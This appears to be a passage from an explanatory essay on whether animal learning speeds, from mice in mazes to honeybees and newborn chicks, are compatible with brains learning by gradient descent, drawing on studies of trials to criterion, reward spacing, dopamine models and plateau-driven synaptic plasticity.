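The argument is a serious problem for perturbation learning if all synapses matter equally. The table shows how many trials are needed to reduce the loss to 1% if the curvature is equal in the directions that matter and zero in the others. Each trial is assumed to last ten seconds and to measure the effect of a perturbation without noise.

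| Effective rank | Trials | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53 | 9 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4,600 | 13 hours |
| 1 million | 4.6 million | 1.5 years |
| 100 trillion | 460 trillion | 150 million years |

Perturbation learning is practical in the first two cases but impossible in the last. The mice that learned to turn a wheel took a median of 3,376 trials, which would be enough for an effective rank of about 700 under these ideal conditions. With noisy rewards, the same number of trials would only be enough for a lower rank. Nobody has measured the effective rank of the tasks that animals learn, so we can't conclude from the number of synapses alone that learning from a shared reward is too slow.

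A learner also doesn't have to determine every synapse separately. The digit network has about 79,000 weights, more than the 60,000 images in its training set, and it still learns to recognise digits in new images. Many settings of the weights do the task equally well, and learning only has to find one. Evolution can also provide a useful starting point, which leaves less for experience to change.

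Having far fewer seconds than synapses limits any method that learns only from rewards, so it isn't an argument against gradient descent in general. A brain that learns by predicting its senses gets much more information. If a million neurons each received their own error every 200 ms, they would receive over 10 quadrillion error values in 80 years, or more than 100 for every synapse. Many of those values would be redundant, but lack of time would no longer rule out gradient descent.

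## How fast animals learn, across tasks and species

The last premise in the case against gradient descent in animals is that they learn in few trials. Whether they do depends on the task, even within one species, and on how one measures speed.

The usual measure of learning speed is trials to criterion, the number of experiences an animal needs before its behaviour meets a set standard. The choice of standard can decide the result. In *Cognitive processes are robust to early environmental conditions in two lizard species*, both species completed an associative learning task, although both had failed one in an earlier experiment. The task design or the criterion for success may explain the difference.

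Elapsed time also includes the minutes or days between trials, when an animal may rest, explore or replay what happened. Bits per experience accounts for how much there is to learn. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and choosing among A equally likely options takes log₂A bits.

### Mice at a steering wheel and in a labyrinth

Mice can be slow to learn even a choice between two actions. In a study by Liebana and colleagues, mice needed thousands of trials to learn which way to turn a wheel when a pattern appeared on a screen.

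Rosenberg, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave mice a more natural problem in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration*. They connected each mouse's cage to a dark maze and left the animal alone for seven hours. The maze had 64 dead ends, each six junctions from the entrance. One dead end had a port that gave thirsty mice a drop of water, at most once every 90 seconds. At each junction a mouse had three ways to go, including back, so specifying the shortest route took 6 × log₂3 ≈ 9.5 bits.

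All ten thirsty mice found the water port within 2,000 seconds. Their rate of wrong turns on the way from the entrance to the water then fell to about 37% of its starting value after ten rewards. Late in the night, about 75% of runs to water had no wrong turns. Rosenberg and colleagues describe this as making correct 10-bit choices after only ten rewards, and estimate that the mice learned about 1,000 times faster than mice in two-choice tasks.

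That description is slightly generous, because a mouse that still makes 37% of its original errors has not mastered the route. Counting only rewards also leaves out what the mice learned by exploring. Ten rewards take at least 13.5 minutes because of the 90-second delay. A mouse in the maze makes about 2,000 navigation decisions an hour, so it would make at least 450 in that time and have far more than ten experiences to learn from. This gives at most about 0.02 bits per decision, which is still a few hundred times the rate in the wheel task.

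The mice might also have followed scent trails instead of remembering the route. To test this, Rosenberg and colleagues rotated the maze by 180 degrees after four mice had learned it, so that any scent on the floor or walls led to the wrong dead end. Three of the four still went to the water port first. Visits to the wrong dead end rose by a factor of 1.8, so the mice noticed the change, but they visited the water port five times as often as that dead end. The test came several hours into the night, so it can't show whether scent helped the mice early in learning.

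### Did the mice have sudden insights?

Some mice seemed to improve all at once. One found the water after 75 seconds, but its reward rate jumped fivefold only at 1,380 seconds. At 2,070 seconds it began making long, direct trips to the water from distant parts of the maze five times as often as before. Rosenberg and colleagues found such abrupt changes in at least five of the ten thirsty mice, and suggest that these changes reflect moments of insight.

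The journal *eLife* published the reviewers' objections with the paper. Mathis, the editor who summarised them, wrote that the original statistical test was biased because it compared a sudden step with a curve that rises forever. The delay at the port limited the mice to 40 rewards an hour, so such a curve would fit badly even if the mice had learned gradually. The reviewers also pointed out that a fresh scent mark could act as a landmark and produce a sudden improvement without any sudden change in the brain.

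Rosenberg and colleagues replaced the test with a fitted S-shaped curve that can be steep or shallow. About half of the mice still had very steep curves, so the abrupt changes in behaviour are probably real. But the timing of these changes is only precise to about 200 seconds, long enough for a mouse to make more than 100 decisions.

Gradual learning can also produce a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose a mouse always takes the turn it values most. The wrong turn has a value of 0.505, and the value of the correct turn rises by 0.01 on each visit. The mouse will choose wrongly until the value of the correct turn rises from 0.50 to 0.51, and correctly after that. Its behaviour changes completely on one visit, even though the value rises by the same amount on every visit.

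### From one bit per experience to less than a thousandth

Meister (2022), in *Learning, fast and slow*, compared learning rates over a wide range of tasks. Meister measures a task's complexity by the most information an animal can carry over from its experience to its later behaviour. If the animal must choose one of A actions in each of S situations, this comes to

S × log₂A

A rat that learns to freeze at a sound chooses between two actions in one situation, so it learns 1 bit. A child who learns to point to the kangaroo in a book of 26 animals learns log₂26 = 4.7 bits. The table applies the formula to several of Meister's examples, with two adjustments. The mice at the wheel were right only 85% of the time, so they learned about 0.8 bits instead of 2. For the tapping task, Meister compared the rats' timing before and after training.

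| Task | Bits | Experiences | Bits per experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rat or mouse learns to fear a stimulus | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mouse learns a route through a labyrinth | 9.5 | 10 | 1 |
| Cat learns to open a puzzle box | 8 | 5 to 20 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Monkey learns to reach for one of eight places | 24 | 8,500 | 0.003 |
| Mouse learns to turn a wheel left or right | 0.8 | 10,000 | 0.00008 |
| Rat learns to tap twice, 700 milliseconds apart | 0.55 | 14,000 | 0.00004 |

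Meister describes two separate groups of tasks, one learned at about 1 bit per experience and the other at 0.0001 bits or less. The reaching monkeys don't fit this division well, because even at only 80% accuracy, their rate is more than ten times the upper limit of the slow group. Learning rates still vary enormously across tasks, and task complexity doesn't explain the variation, because some of the simplest tasks take the longest to learn.

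People also learn some things very slowly. Meister estimates that after five years of perhaps 100 drives a day, a professional golfer's control over a shot amounts to about 11 bits. The golfer therefore learns roughly 0.00006 bits per drive.

The tasks animals learn quickly tend to involve things they do in the wild, such as finding food, escaping and avoiding danger. Meister suggests that a mouse has little reason to expect turning a wheel to produce water. If this hypothesis starts out 1,000 times less plausible than an ordinary one, the mouse should need evidence 1,000 times stronger to accept it, which might explain why it takes thousands of trials to learn.

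A low initial probability would not by itself make learning this slow, because each independent piece of evidence multiplies the odds. If each trial made the hypothesis twice as likely relative to its rivals, ten trials would multiply the odds by 1,024, enough to cancel an initial disadvantage of about 1,000 to 1. For the process to take 10,000 trials, each one could multiply the odds by only about 1.0007. An unnatural task may well be harder to learn, but part of the reason must be that the animal gets almost no information from each trial, perhaps because it isn't attending to the relevant part of the screen.

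### Averaged curves and individual honeybees

Many published learning curves are group averages, and averaging can make sudden learning look gradual. Honeybees are an example. A bee extends its proboscis, or tongue, when sugar touches its antennae. If an odour comes just before the sugar, the bee learns to do so in response to the odour alone.

*Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* (Pamir, Szyszka and colleagues, 2014) reanalysed 25 datasets on 3,298 bees. Of the bees that ever responded to the odour, 54% did so after one pairing with sugar. Once a bee had responded, it responded on about 86% of later trials. But in experiments long enough for the group's learning curve to level off, about 21% of bees never responded.

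In one group of 118 bees, for example, 20% never responded and the rest responded on 88% of trials once they had begun. The average therefore levelled off near 70%, although neither kind of bee typically responded at that rate.

The shape of the averaged curve is equally misleading. The standard theory of this kind of learning, the Rescorla–Wagner model, describes a single animal whose association with the odour has strength v. After each pairing, the strength changes according to

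v(new) = v + α(λ − v)

where λ is the greatest strength the reward can support and α is the learning rate. This is gradient descent with one weight, because λ − v is the slope of the loss ½(λ − v)² with its sign reversed. The table compares the bees with an imaginary one that follows the rule with λ = 1 and α = 0.54.

| Pairings so far | Responding bees that had begun to respond | Chance that the imaginary bee responds |
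|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 2 | 81% | 79% |
| 3 | 96% | 90% |

The two columns are similar, although the real bees mostly switched from not responding to responding, while the imaginary bee improves a little each time. The average alone cannot distinguish them. Pamir and colleagues kept the Rescorla–Wagner rule but let α and λ differ between bees. In their model, a bee that learns at once has a high α, and one that never responds has a low λ. Abrupt learning by individuals is therefore compatible with a gradient rule that takes large steps.

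*Behavioral and genetic correlates of heterogeneity in learning performance in individual honeybees* reports a continuous range of learning ability rather than a neat split between learners and non-learners. The bees varied mainly because they learned odours at different speeds.

Honeybees also seem to learn colours more slowly than odours. In *The impact of landscape complexity and composition on honey bee visual learning*, Hollands, Snaddon and colleagues (2025) tested 934 bees from 12 hives in southern England. Each bee twice tasted sugar on a yellow strip and salt on a blue one, then chose between the colours in five tests. Just over 400 bees chose yellow in the first test, which is slightly worse than chance, and just over 600 did in the fifth.

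That final score of about 64% could mean every bee had a slight preference for yellow, or that about 29% had learned the colours and the rest were guessing. Scores also varied with the hive's surroundings, from about 50% to 80%. Bees did better where the landscape was more diverse and worse where it contained more boundaries between habitats. An estimate of how fast honeybees learn would therefore depend on the sense tested and on where the bees lived.

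### Comparing one species with another

Collado, Montaner and colleagues (*Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees*, 2021) caught 120 wild bees of 16 species and gave each one seven lessons in which one colour meant sugar and another meant water. In a final test without sugar, species with larger brains chose the right colour more often.

The evidence is better for absolute brain size than for relative brain size. For relative size, the 95% interval for the effect on the final test ran from −0.80 to 9.87, so the data are compatible with no effect. Larger bees have larger brains, but they may also differ in eyesight, hunger or tolerance of captivity. The study averaged fewer than eight bees per species. Collado and colleagues left out another 45 bees, from three other genera, that ignored the strips or did not react. Counting them as poor learners would have been a mistake, but excluding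 them limits the comparison to species that took part.

The psychologist Macphail argued in the 1980s that problems like these could account for every reported difference in intelligence among vertebrates other than humans. Macphail's null hypothesis was that there are "no differences, either qualitative or quantitative, among vertebrates". One species may solve a problem faster than another because of what Macphail called contextual variables, such as senses, motivation and the movements the task requires.

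Most of Macphail's colleagues disliked the idea. Colombo, Scarf and Zentall (2021), in *The Comparative Psychology of Intelligence*, recall that two critics called it "the epitaph on the head stone of comparative cognition". But nearly all the contributors to their collection of articles, published more than thirty years later, accepted that vertebrates do not differ in the kinds of intelligence they have, though most thought that some species learn faster or use an ability more flexibly than others.

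Some experiments support Macphail's warning about context. *The ephemeral reward task* (Zentall, Case and colleagues, 2018) examines a task in which an animal chooses between two identical pieces of food on different backgrounds, A and B. Taking the food on A ends the trial, but an animal that takes the food on B first may eat the food on A as well. Cleaner fish and parrots easily learn to choose B, but pigeons and rats fail unless the experimenters discourage impulsive choices. A ranking based on the ordinary version of the task would place cleaner fish above rats, even though the rats' main difficulty seems to be impulsiveness.

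Honeybees can also do surprisingly well in tasks designed to suit them. Colombo and Scarf (2020), in *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?*, describe bees that learned to pick whichever of two patterns matched one they had just seen. The bees then applied the rule to stimuli from a different sense, a transfer no one had shown even in non-human primates.

Macphail's critics reply that context cannot explain everything. Bastos and Taylor (2020), in *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence*, argue that research on birds shows real differences in intelligence between species. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, cite a comparison of two kinds of visual sorting task. Non-human primates learned faster when they could ignore all but one feature, but pigeons did not. This is better evidence than a difference in overall speed,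 because hunger or poor eyesight would probably slow an animal in both tasks.

The null hypothesis may be impossible to refute. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* (Zentall, 2021) points out that nobody can be sure of having made every contextual variable suitable for each species. This makes the hypothesis weak as a theory of intelligence, but anyone inferring a species' learning rule from how fast it learns must account for the same variables.

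Motivation alone can have a very large effect on learning, even among animals of the same species doing the same task. In one of Pamir and colleagues' datasets, researchers had tested how readily each honeybee extended its proboscis to weak sugar solutions before training the bees to respond to an odour. Only 6% of the most responsive bees never learned to respond to the odour, compared with 85% of the least responsive.

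An animal may also know more than its behaviour shows. Of the bees that never responded during training, about 24% responded to the odour a day later. These bees were poor at telling the trained odour from a new one, so some of their responses may reflect a general readiness to respond.

Fast learning is not always an advantage. Evans, Smith and Raine (2017, *Fast learning in free-foraging bumble bees*) measured how fast 85 bumblebees learned colours in the laboratory, then followed them in the field. Fast and slow learners collected food at similar rates, but the fast learners brought back less over their lifetimes. A species whose neurons are capable of fast learning may therefore still learn slowly, because learning faster would not help it.

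### The same lesson at different intervals

Even for one species and one task, the number of trials needed to learn depends heavily on the schedule. In *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026) played a quarter-second tone to thirsty mice and gave them a drop of sugar water about a second later. They counted a mouse as having learned when it began to lick in response to the tone, before the sugar water arrived.

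Burke and colleagues found that mice given sugar about once a minute took 94 trials on average to learn, while those given it every ten minutes took 8.8. Both groups trained for about an hour a day. The researchers also tried other intervals, and the total training time (the number of trials multiplied by the interval) hardly changed until the interval reached an hour.

| Time between trials | Trials to learn | Approximate training time |
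|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 176 | 88 minutes |
| 60 seconds | 94 | 94 minutes |
| 300 seconds | 16.7 | 84 minutes |
| 600 seconds | 8.8 | 88 minutes |
| 3,600 seconds | 3.6 | 216 minutes |

Removing nine out of ten trials did not slow the mice's learning. The pattern did not hold at the longest interval, where it predicts learning in 1.3 trials.

Burke and colleagues ruled out several simpler explanations for the faster learning on the ten-minute schedule. Mice on that schedule had only six trials a day, which might have made each drop of sugar more novel or more welcome, but mice that had six trials a day, one minute apart, still learned slowly. They also learned slowly when they stayed in the apparatus for another 55 minutes after their last trial, so spending more time there without sugar did not help. Mice on the ten-minute schedule still learned in about nine trials when a different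 tone played every minute between trials.

How fast the mice learned depended on the interval between rewards, not between tones. When the tone came every minute but sugar followed it only half the time, the average interval between rewards doubled and the mice needed half as many rewards to learn, 45 instead of about 91. Learning speed also seems to depend on the interval between rewards of the same kind. Mice that received two extra drinks of chocolate milk between sugar trials learned in 12 trials, whereas they should have needed about 27 if all rewards had counted equally.

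The dopamine response to the tone followed the same pattern, appearing after about 36 trials on the one-minute schedule and 3.6 on the ten-minute schedule, well before the mice began to lick. Two mice that received sugar on half the trials never started licking at the tone, but their dopamine responded to it, so the usual behavioural criterion would miss that they had learned the association.

The time between trials also affects the comparison between natural and laboratory tasks. Learning to lick at the tone is worth 1 bit by Meister's count, but the same species learns this task at 0.006 bits per trial when trials are 30 seconds apart and 0.11 when they are ten minutes apart, a difference of about 20 times. The labyrinth had at least 90 seconds between rewards. If trials in a two-choice task came every ten seconds and the same rule applied, spacing would account for a factor of nine, regardless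 of how natural the tasks were. That is a small part of the gap between the labyrinth and the wheel.

### A learning rate that depends on time

A learning rule with a fixed rate per trial can't explain these results. Suppose the mice follow the Rescorla–Wagner rule with λ = 1 and start to lick when the association reaches a strength of 0.5. If they start after 94 trials, the learning rate α must be about 0.0073. With the same α, a mouse on the ten-minute schedule would reach a strength of only 0.06 after 8.8 trials. It would also need 94 trials to start licking, which would take almost 16 hours of training.

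The rule works if the learning rate grows with the time since the last reward. Let α = κT, where T is the interval and κ is a constant. After n trials, the error that remains is

(1 − κT)ⁿ ≈ e^(−κnT)

as long as κT is small. The result depends only on nT, the total training time, as it did for the mice. Each update still goes in the direction of the gradient, and only its size has changed. The experiment is therefore evidence against a fixed step size, not against gradient descent. The growth must stop somewhere between ten minutes and an hour, because otherwise mice on the longest schedule would have learned by their second trial.

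Replay could make the learning rate depend on time. If each replay changes the synapses slightly, longer intervals allow more replays and therefore more change. Burke and colleagues doubt this explanation. In one of their experiments, unrewarded tones were far more frequent than rewarded ones and should have dominated the replay, yet the unrewarded tones did not slow learning. The researchers accept that this objection fails if the brain mainly replays rewarded experiences.

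Burke and colleagues prefer a different kind of model, called ANCCR, in which learning works backwards from rewards. When a reward arrives, the animal updates its estimate of how often the cue comes before that reward. Bayes' rule then converts this into how often the reward follows the cue:

P(reward | cue) = P(cue | reward) × P(reward) / P(cue)

If the cue comes before every reward but is twice as common as the reward, the result is 1 × ½, or 50%. The calculation only makes sense if all its terms describe the same stretch of the past. The animal updates the overall frequencies of cues and rewards continuously, but it updates P(cue | reward) only when a reward arrives. If rewards become ten times rarer, each of those updates must count ten times as much to cover the same period. The model's structure therefore makes the size of each update depend on the time between rewards.

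### The defence of temporal-difference learning

The rival theory is temporal-difference learning, the usual explanation of dopamine signals. At each moment, the learner predicts future reward. At the next moment, it compares that prediction with any reward that has arrived plus its new prediction, slightly discounted because it lies further ahead. The difference is the reward prediction error, which the learner uses to correct the earlier prediction. If we treat the reward plus the discounted new prediction as a fixed target, each correction is a gradient step on the squared error.

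Burke and colleagues fitted both theories to their data. An ordinary temporal-difference model did much worse than ANCCR because it needed more training time when the trials were further apart. A version whose learning rate grew with the interval between trials came close, but it still needed somewhat more training time at long intervals and did not reproduce the final size of the dopamine responses. Burke and colleagues call this adjustment ad hoc because nothing in the theory requires it. That is a fair criticism of the theory as an explanation, but it is not evidence that brains lack such a learning rate.

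They also found that when mice received sugar half the time, dopamine began to respond to the tone after about 25 unrewarded trials, but did not dip when the sugar was missing until about 107 unrewarded trials. In standard temporal-difference models, the two responses develop together or the dip comes first.

ANCCR has failed a different test. Qian, Burrell and colleagues (2025), in *Prospective contingency explains behavior and dopamine signals during associative learning*, taught mice that an odour predicted water 75% of the time. They then gave the mice extra water between these trials, which a second odour signalled for some mice but not for others. Mice that received unsignalled water licked less in response to the original odour, and their dopamine response to it shrank. In mice that received signalled water, licking did not fall and the dopamine response fell much less.

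Temporal-difference learning can explain this because the error at the odour is the rise in predicted reward that the odour causes. For example, if the prediction normally rises from 0.1 to 0.7, the error is 0.6. If water may arrive at any moment, the prediction before the odour might already be 0.3, and the rise to 0.7 gives an error of only 0.4. If another odour always announces the extra water, the mouse has less reason to expect water just before the original odour. The explanation works only if the model represents how expectation changes between trials. Qian and colleagues got the best results from a model in which the mouse becomes more confident, as time passes, that the next trial is about to start.

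ANCCR predicts nearly the same response in both groups, because the extra rewards were equally frequent. Qian and colleagues tried about 21,000 combinations of its settings, and none reproduced the result. But they did not vary the time between trials as Burke and colleagues did, and they acknowledge that temporal-difference models with fixed learning rates cannot adjust to different timescales as ANCCR can, so neither model explains both studies' results.

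Neither outcome would settle whether brains follow gradients. ANCCR's estimate of how often a cue comes before a reward is a kind of running average, and moving a running average towards each new observation is also a gradient step on squared error. The two theories differ over what the brain predicts and when it updates the prediction. Qian and colleagues reproduced their results with an artificial network that learned its predictions by backpropagation, although they consider its training method biologically implausible.

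### What speed can say about the learning rule

Fast learning does not rule out gradient descent. In the one-weight network, a step size of 0.125 would take the weight from 1 to 3 in a single step, where the loss is zero. Large networks need smaller steps because many examples share their weights. One-trial learning in animals is therefore hard to explain with small, dense updates.

Slow learning is also weak evidence for gradient descent. A mouse that needs thousands of trials may be making small gradient steps, but it may also be attending to the wrong thing, receiving its rewards too close together, or sticking to a habit that conflicts with the task.

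Speed is more informative about learning from a single shared reward. In the ideal case, perturbation learning reduces the loss to 37% of its starting value in about r + 2 trials, where r is the effective rank. If we treat wrong turns as the loss, the mice in the labyrinth achieved this reduction in about ten rewards, which implies an effective rank of about 8. Learning a separate preference among three options at each of six junctions would involve 12 directions and take about 14 rewards. Rewards alone could therefore almost account for the mice's speed, but only if each reward measured the effect of a random change without noise. Real mice vary too much from run to run for that, so they probably also used what they had learned by exploring, or received more specific feedback than a shared reward.

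A better test would measure how learning speed changes with the size of the problem. Experimenters could use a brain-computer interface to give each of ten neurons its own target level of activity, base the reward on the total squared error, and then repeat the experiment with 100 neurons. If the neurons learn from random changes and a shared reward, the number of trials needed for the same proportional improvement should grow from about 12 to about 102. If each neuron receives its own error, the extra neurons need not add many trials. Both experiments would need to use the same species, sense and kind of reward and, given Burke and colleagues' results, the same time between rewards.

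## How slow and fast learning can work together

The main reply to the speed objection is that fast learning relies on existing representations, which are patterns of brain activity that stand for things in the world. A honeybee that links an odour with sugar after one pairing already has a working sense of smell, and a mouse that learns a maze within about ten rewards can already recognise a junction. These representations may have taken a lifetime or many generations to develop. If gradient descent built them, animals could depend on it and still learn quickly.

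Meister uses this idea to explain why animals learn some tasks thousands of times faster than others. If a brain already has neurons that respond selectively to the events in a task, it can link those neurons at once. Otherwise, it must first develop them, which is slow. Meanwhile, coincidences interfere with learning the rule the experimenter wants to teach. If water arrives three times in a row on the side where a mouse happens to have an itch, the mouse may briefly associate the water with the itch instead.

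### One lesson, with and without the right features

Suppose a bird can safely eat red round berries and green long ones, but red long berries and green round ones make it ill. It has four neurons that respond to one feature each, either red, green, round or long. Each has a synapse onto an "eat" neuron and another onto an "avoid" neuron, and all the synapses start with a strength of zero. The bird learns by a Hebbian rule, which adds 1 to a synapse's strength whenever the two neurons it connects are active at the same time.

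After one experience with each kind of berry, every feature has occurred once with eating and once with avoiding, so all eight synapses have a strength of 1. Any berry now sends a signal of 2 to both output neurons, and the bird has learned nothing useful. More practice can't help. Let d be the strength of a feature's synapse onto "eat" minus the strength of its synapse onto "avoid". To choose correctly, the bird needs

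d(red) + d(round) > 0 and d(green) + d(long) > 0

d(red) + d(long) < 0 and d(green) + d(round) < 0

Adding the two conditions in the first line shows that the sum of all four values must be positive, but adding the two in the second shows that the same sum must be negative. No synaptic strengths can meet both requirements, so gradient descent on these synapses would fail too.

If the bird has four neurons that each respond to one combination, such as red and long, a single bad experience with a red long berry strengthens one synapse, from the "red long" neuron to "avoid", and affects no other berry. One experience with each kind of berry is enough to learn all four. Meister shows the same effect in a simulated network with ten stimulus neurons and ten action neurons. The network recalled every pairing when each stimulus and each action had its own neuron, but confused many of them when each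 was spread over three neurons.

If every combination of features has its own neurons, what the bird learns about long red berries doesn't carry over to long orange ones. With 20 features that can each be present or absent, the brain would also need neurons for about a million combinations. A brain therefore needs to represent the combinations that matter, and finding them is the same credit assignment problem as in the hidden layer.

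Random wiring can partly solve this problem. Neurons that each add up a random selection of inputs and fire only above a threshold will together respond to many different combinations. With enough of these neurons, a single layer of adjustable synapses can usually separate good events from bad ones. Meister says that the insect mushroom body and the vertebrate cerebellum are thought to work this way. So part of the head start may not require learning.

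### A place field from a single event

Even with the right neurons, learning is slow if each synapse needs many repetitions to change. Learning rules based on the order of single spikes usually need many repetitions, and they work only when the spikes are milliseconds apart. *Behavioral Timescale Synaptic Plasticity* (Madar, Milstein and colleagues, 2025) reviews a much faster kind of change. Most of the evidence comes from place cells in CA1, a region of the hippocampus. A place cell fires when the animal is in a particular location, called the cell's place field.

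1. As a mouse runs along a track, each input that is active leaves a trace at its synapse, which fades over several seconds.
2. Strong input to the neuron's dendrites sets off a plateau potential, a large electrical event that lasts at least 50 ms and makes the neuron fire a burst of spikes.
3. Synapses that still have a trace grow stronger. Inputs that arrive in the few seconds after the plateau can also strengthen, though over a shorter period.
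4. When the mouse next approaches the same place, those inputs make the neuron fire.

A synapse changes only when its own trace combines with a signal from the plateau. That signal reaches many synapses, but the change is specific to the inputs that were active.

Because the trace is long, faster running should produce wider place fields, and experiments have confirmed that it does. If the plateau occurs when a mouse reaches the 100 cm mark, an input that was active two seconds earlier corresponds to the 60 cm mark if the mouse was running at 20 cm per second, and to the 20 cm mark if it was running at 40 cm per second.

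Researchers can also create place fields deliberately. In *All-optical physiology resolves a synaptic basis for behavioral timescale plasticity*, Fan, Kim and colleagues (2023) used light to activate single CA1 neurons while mice were at chosen places in a virtual world, and the neurons went on to represent those places. *Rapid formation of non-spatial hippocampal representations* reports a similar effect with odours. In mice learning an odour memory task, single neurons developed new responses to odours after researchers triggered large plateau-like events in them.

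Quanta Magazine's *A New Type of Neuroplasticity Rewires the Brain After a Single Experience* (2026) reports that neurons fired at the chosen location 99.5% of the time after one experimentally triggered plateau. But Madar and colleagues note that experimenters generally repeat the stimulation about five times, and that it is unclear how reliably each attempt produces a plateau. One-shot change in a neuron is different from one-shot learning in an animal. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent neurons acquired place fields abruptly within one lap, but on average only after the mouse had run more than 22 laps.

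Large changes can also erase what a neuron represented before. *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations* reports that plateaus strengthen weak inputs and weaken strong ones, so a plateau far from an existing field can replace it with a new one. So plateaus must be fairly rare for memories to last. Madar and colleagues estimate that plateaus cause plasticity at most 0.5 times per 100 spikes in a new environment, and 0.2 times in a familiar one.

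This mechanism can change synapses substantially in a single trial and link events seconds apart, which removes one objection to fast learning by synapses. It does not show whether the changes follow a gradient. A plateau could deliver an error or target signal, in which case the neuron might take one large step of gradient descent, or it could mark an event as worth storing. Place fields can also form without signs of this plasticity, and researchers don't yet know how much an animal's behaviour depends on it.

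### Similar changes in the cortex

Two preprints from November 2025 report plateau-driven learning in the neocortex of mice. *Plateau potentials are instructive signals for behavioral timescale synaptic plasticity* studied large neurons in layer 5 of the primary visual cortex. Both natural and artificially triggered plateaus quickly and persistently changed how these neurons responded to images. In brain slices, a few plateaus altered particular synapses even when the plateau and the input were seconds apart.

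*Rapid neocortical network modifications via dendritic plateau potential induced plasticity* followed neurons in a higher visual area while mice learned a task. When a new rewarded stimulus appeared, some neurons abruptly changed what they responded to. Plateau potentials could change a neuron's activity from one trial to the next, but rapid trains of ordinary spikes had no effect. Inhibiting the outer dendrites, where plateaus begin, slowed the whole population's adaptation. This result is better evidence that plateaus contribute to learning than the recordings alone, although the inhibition may have affected the neurons in other ways.

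The cortical version may be a different mechanism. Madar and colleagues describe experiments on slices of prefrontal cortex in which the timing rule was very different from the one in CA1. *The grand challenge in cellular neurophysiology* (September 2026) still lists whether this plasticity operates beyond CA1 as an open question. Ordinary spike-timing plasticity may also extend to behavioural timescales when neurons fire in natural, irregular patterns, according to *Irregular and bursty neuronal firing extend spike-timing dependent plasticity window* (Dembitskaya, Valtcheva and colleagues, 2026).

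O'Reilly proposes that output neurons in the cortex change quickly while the rest of the cortex learns slowly. This resembles an older theory in which the hippocampus stores single episodes and the cortex gradually extracts what they have in common. But O'Reilly acknowledges that nobody knows which signal directs the plateaus in the cortex. One candidate is a pathway through the thalamus that carries information about movement.

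### How much the genome can provide

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in 2019 that animals owe most of their abilities to innate wiring rather than to clever learning algorithms. On this view, evolution has prepared each species to learn certain things quickly, and learning within a lifetime is a comparatively small adjustment.

But the genome can't list every connection. A human genome has about 3 billion DNA letters, which hold 6 billion bits at 2 bits each. Storing even one bit for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 17,000 times that many bits. Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck. So the genome has to specify general wiring rules, which the developing brain applies repeatedly.

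Even a rule that takes little information to specify can achieve a lot. When every patch of the retina follows the rule "inhibit your neighbours", the output neurons respond mainly to edges. Meister gives the retina as an example of circuits that depend little or not at all on experience. The edges of objects have mattered to animals for as long as there have been eyes, so evolution had plenty of time to find such a rule. Evolution is much less likely to have produced separate detectors for the thousands of particular objects an animal may need to recognise.

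*Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, by the AI researcher Buckman, compares training a language model by gradient descent to human evolution. It compares human learning to in-context learning, in which a trained model picks up a pattern from examples in its input without changing its weights. Buckman also links evolution to gradient descent mathematically, since under certain assumptions the average change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness.

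On this view, a child who learns "dog" from a few examples benefits from evolution as well as from years of seeing. But Buckman points out that the analogy fails in two ways. A trained language model is far more capable at the start of a conversation than a baby is at birth, and language models have more parameters than human DNA has letters. A model with 66 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, contains about 176 times as many bits as a human genome.

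A more serious difficulty is that the analogy has no place for slow learning during life. Visual cortex needs early experience to develop its sharp tuning, and golfers practise for years. Lasting memories in animals also involve changes to synapses, whereas in-context learning changes no weights. And if evolution did all the slow learning, that would answer the speed objection, but no synapse need have followed a gradient. A rise in a population's fitness is not evidence of gradient descent in a brain.

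### Experience before the lesson

Unsupervised learning needs no rewards or correct answers, so an animal can learn a great deal this way before it receives any reward. For example, an object usually stays in view for some time, and its parts appear and disappear together, so a brain could discover objects by searching for patterns that vary independently. Meister argues that this learning must be slow, because a learner can recognise such regularities only after many observations.

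One of the networks Meister describes does this with simple local rules. Its forward synapses are Hebbian, so each output neuron becomes tuned to inputs that often occur together. The connections between output neurons follow the opposite rule, which increases inhibition between neurons that are active at the same time, so they come to respond to different patterns. Several such stages might build up more abstract features.

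Meister proposes a test in which an animal spends weeks with the stimuli and possible actions of a difficult laboratory task, none of them linked to reward. If the slow part of learning the task is building representations, neurons selective for the key events should appear during this period, and the animal should later learn the task much faster. The first prediction is more useful because the animal could build good representations and still not learn faster. Animals often learn more slowly about a stimulus that has repeatedly led to nothing, an effect called latent inhibition.

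Earlier tasks can also teach an animal how a whole family of problems works. In 1949 the psychologist Harry Harlow described giving monkeys hundreds of problems, each with a new pair of objects, one of which hid food. The monkeys learned the first pairs gradually. By the end they usually chose correctly from the second trial on, because they could tell from the first which object hid the food. The last problems alone would look like one-trial learning, but the monkeys had needed thousands of trials to develop this ability.

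People can shorten the process further by talking. Meister notes that a person can start playing a card game within minutes of hearing the rules, while a monkey would need months to learn them.

### Chicks and networks raised on the same images

To compare an animal's learning with a network's, researchers need to know everything the animal has seen. Newborn chicks make this possible, because they can walk on their first day and don't need a parent. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Pandey, Lee and colleagues, 2024) used an earlier experiment with 35 chicks. Each chick hatched in darkness and then lived alone in a chamber with two display screens. For a week, it saw one virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees.

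In the second week, the chamber showed this object on one screen and an unfamiliar object on the other. Chicks treat the first object they see rather like a parent and stay near it, so the time they spent near each screen showed whether they recognised the object. They recognised it from the familiar range of views and from 11 new ones, even when the new view differed more, pixel by pixel, from what they had seen than the unfamiliar object did.

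Pandey and colleagues then built a copy of the chambers in a video game engine and recorded 10,000 images from a moving agent's viewpoint in each of the four rearing environments. They trained networks on these images, starting from random weights and using no labels. The networks also learned to recognise the object from new views. Those that learned from the fact that successive images usually show the same thing succeeded and failed on similar views to the chicks.

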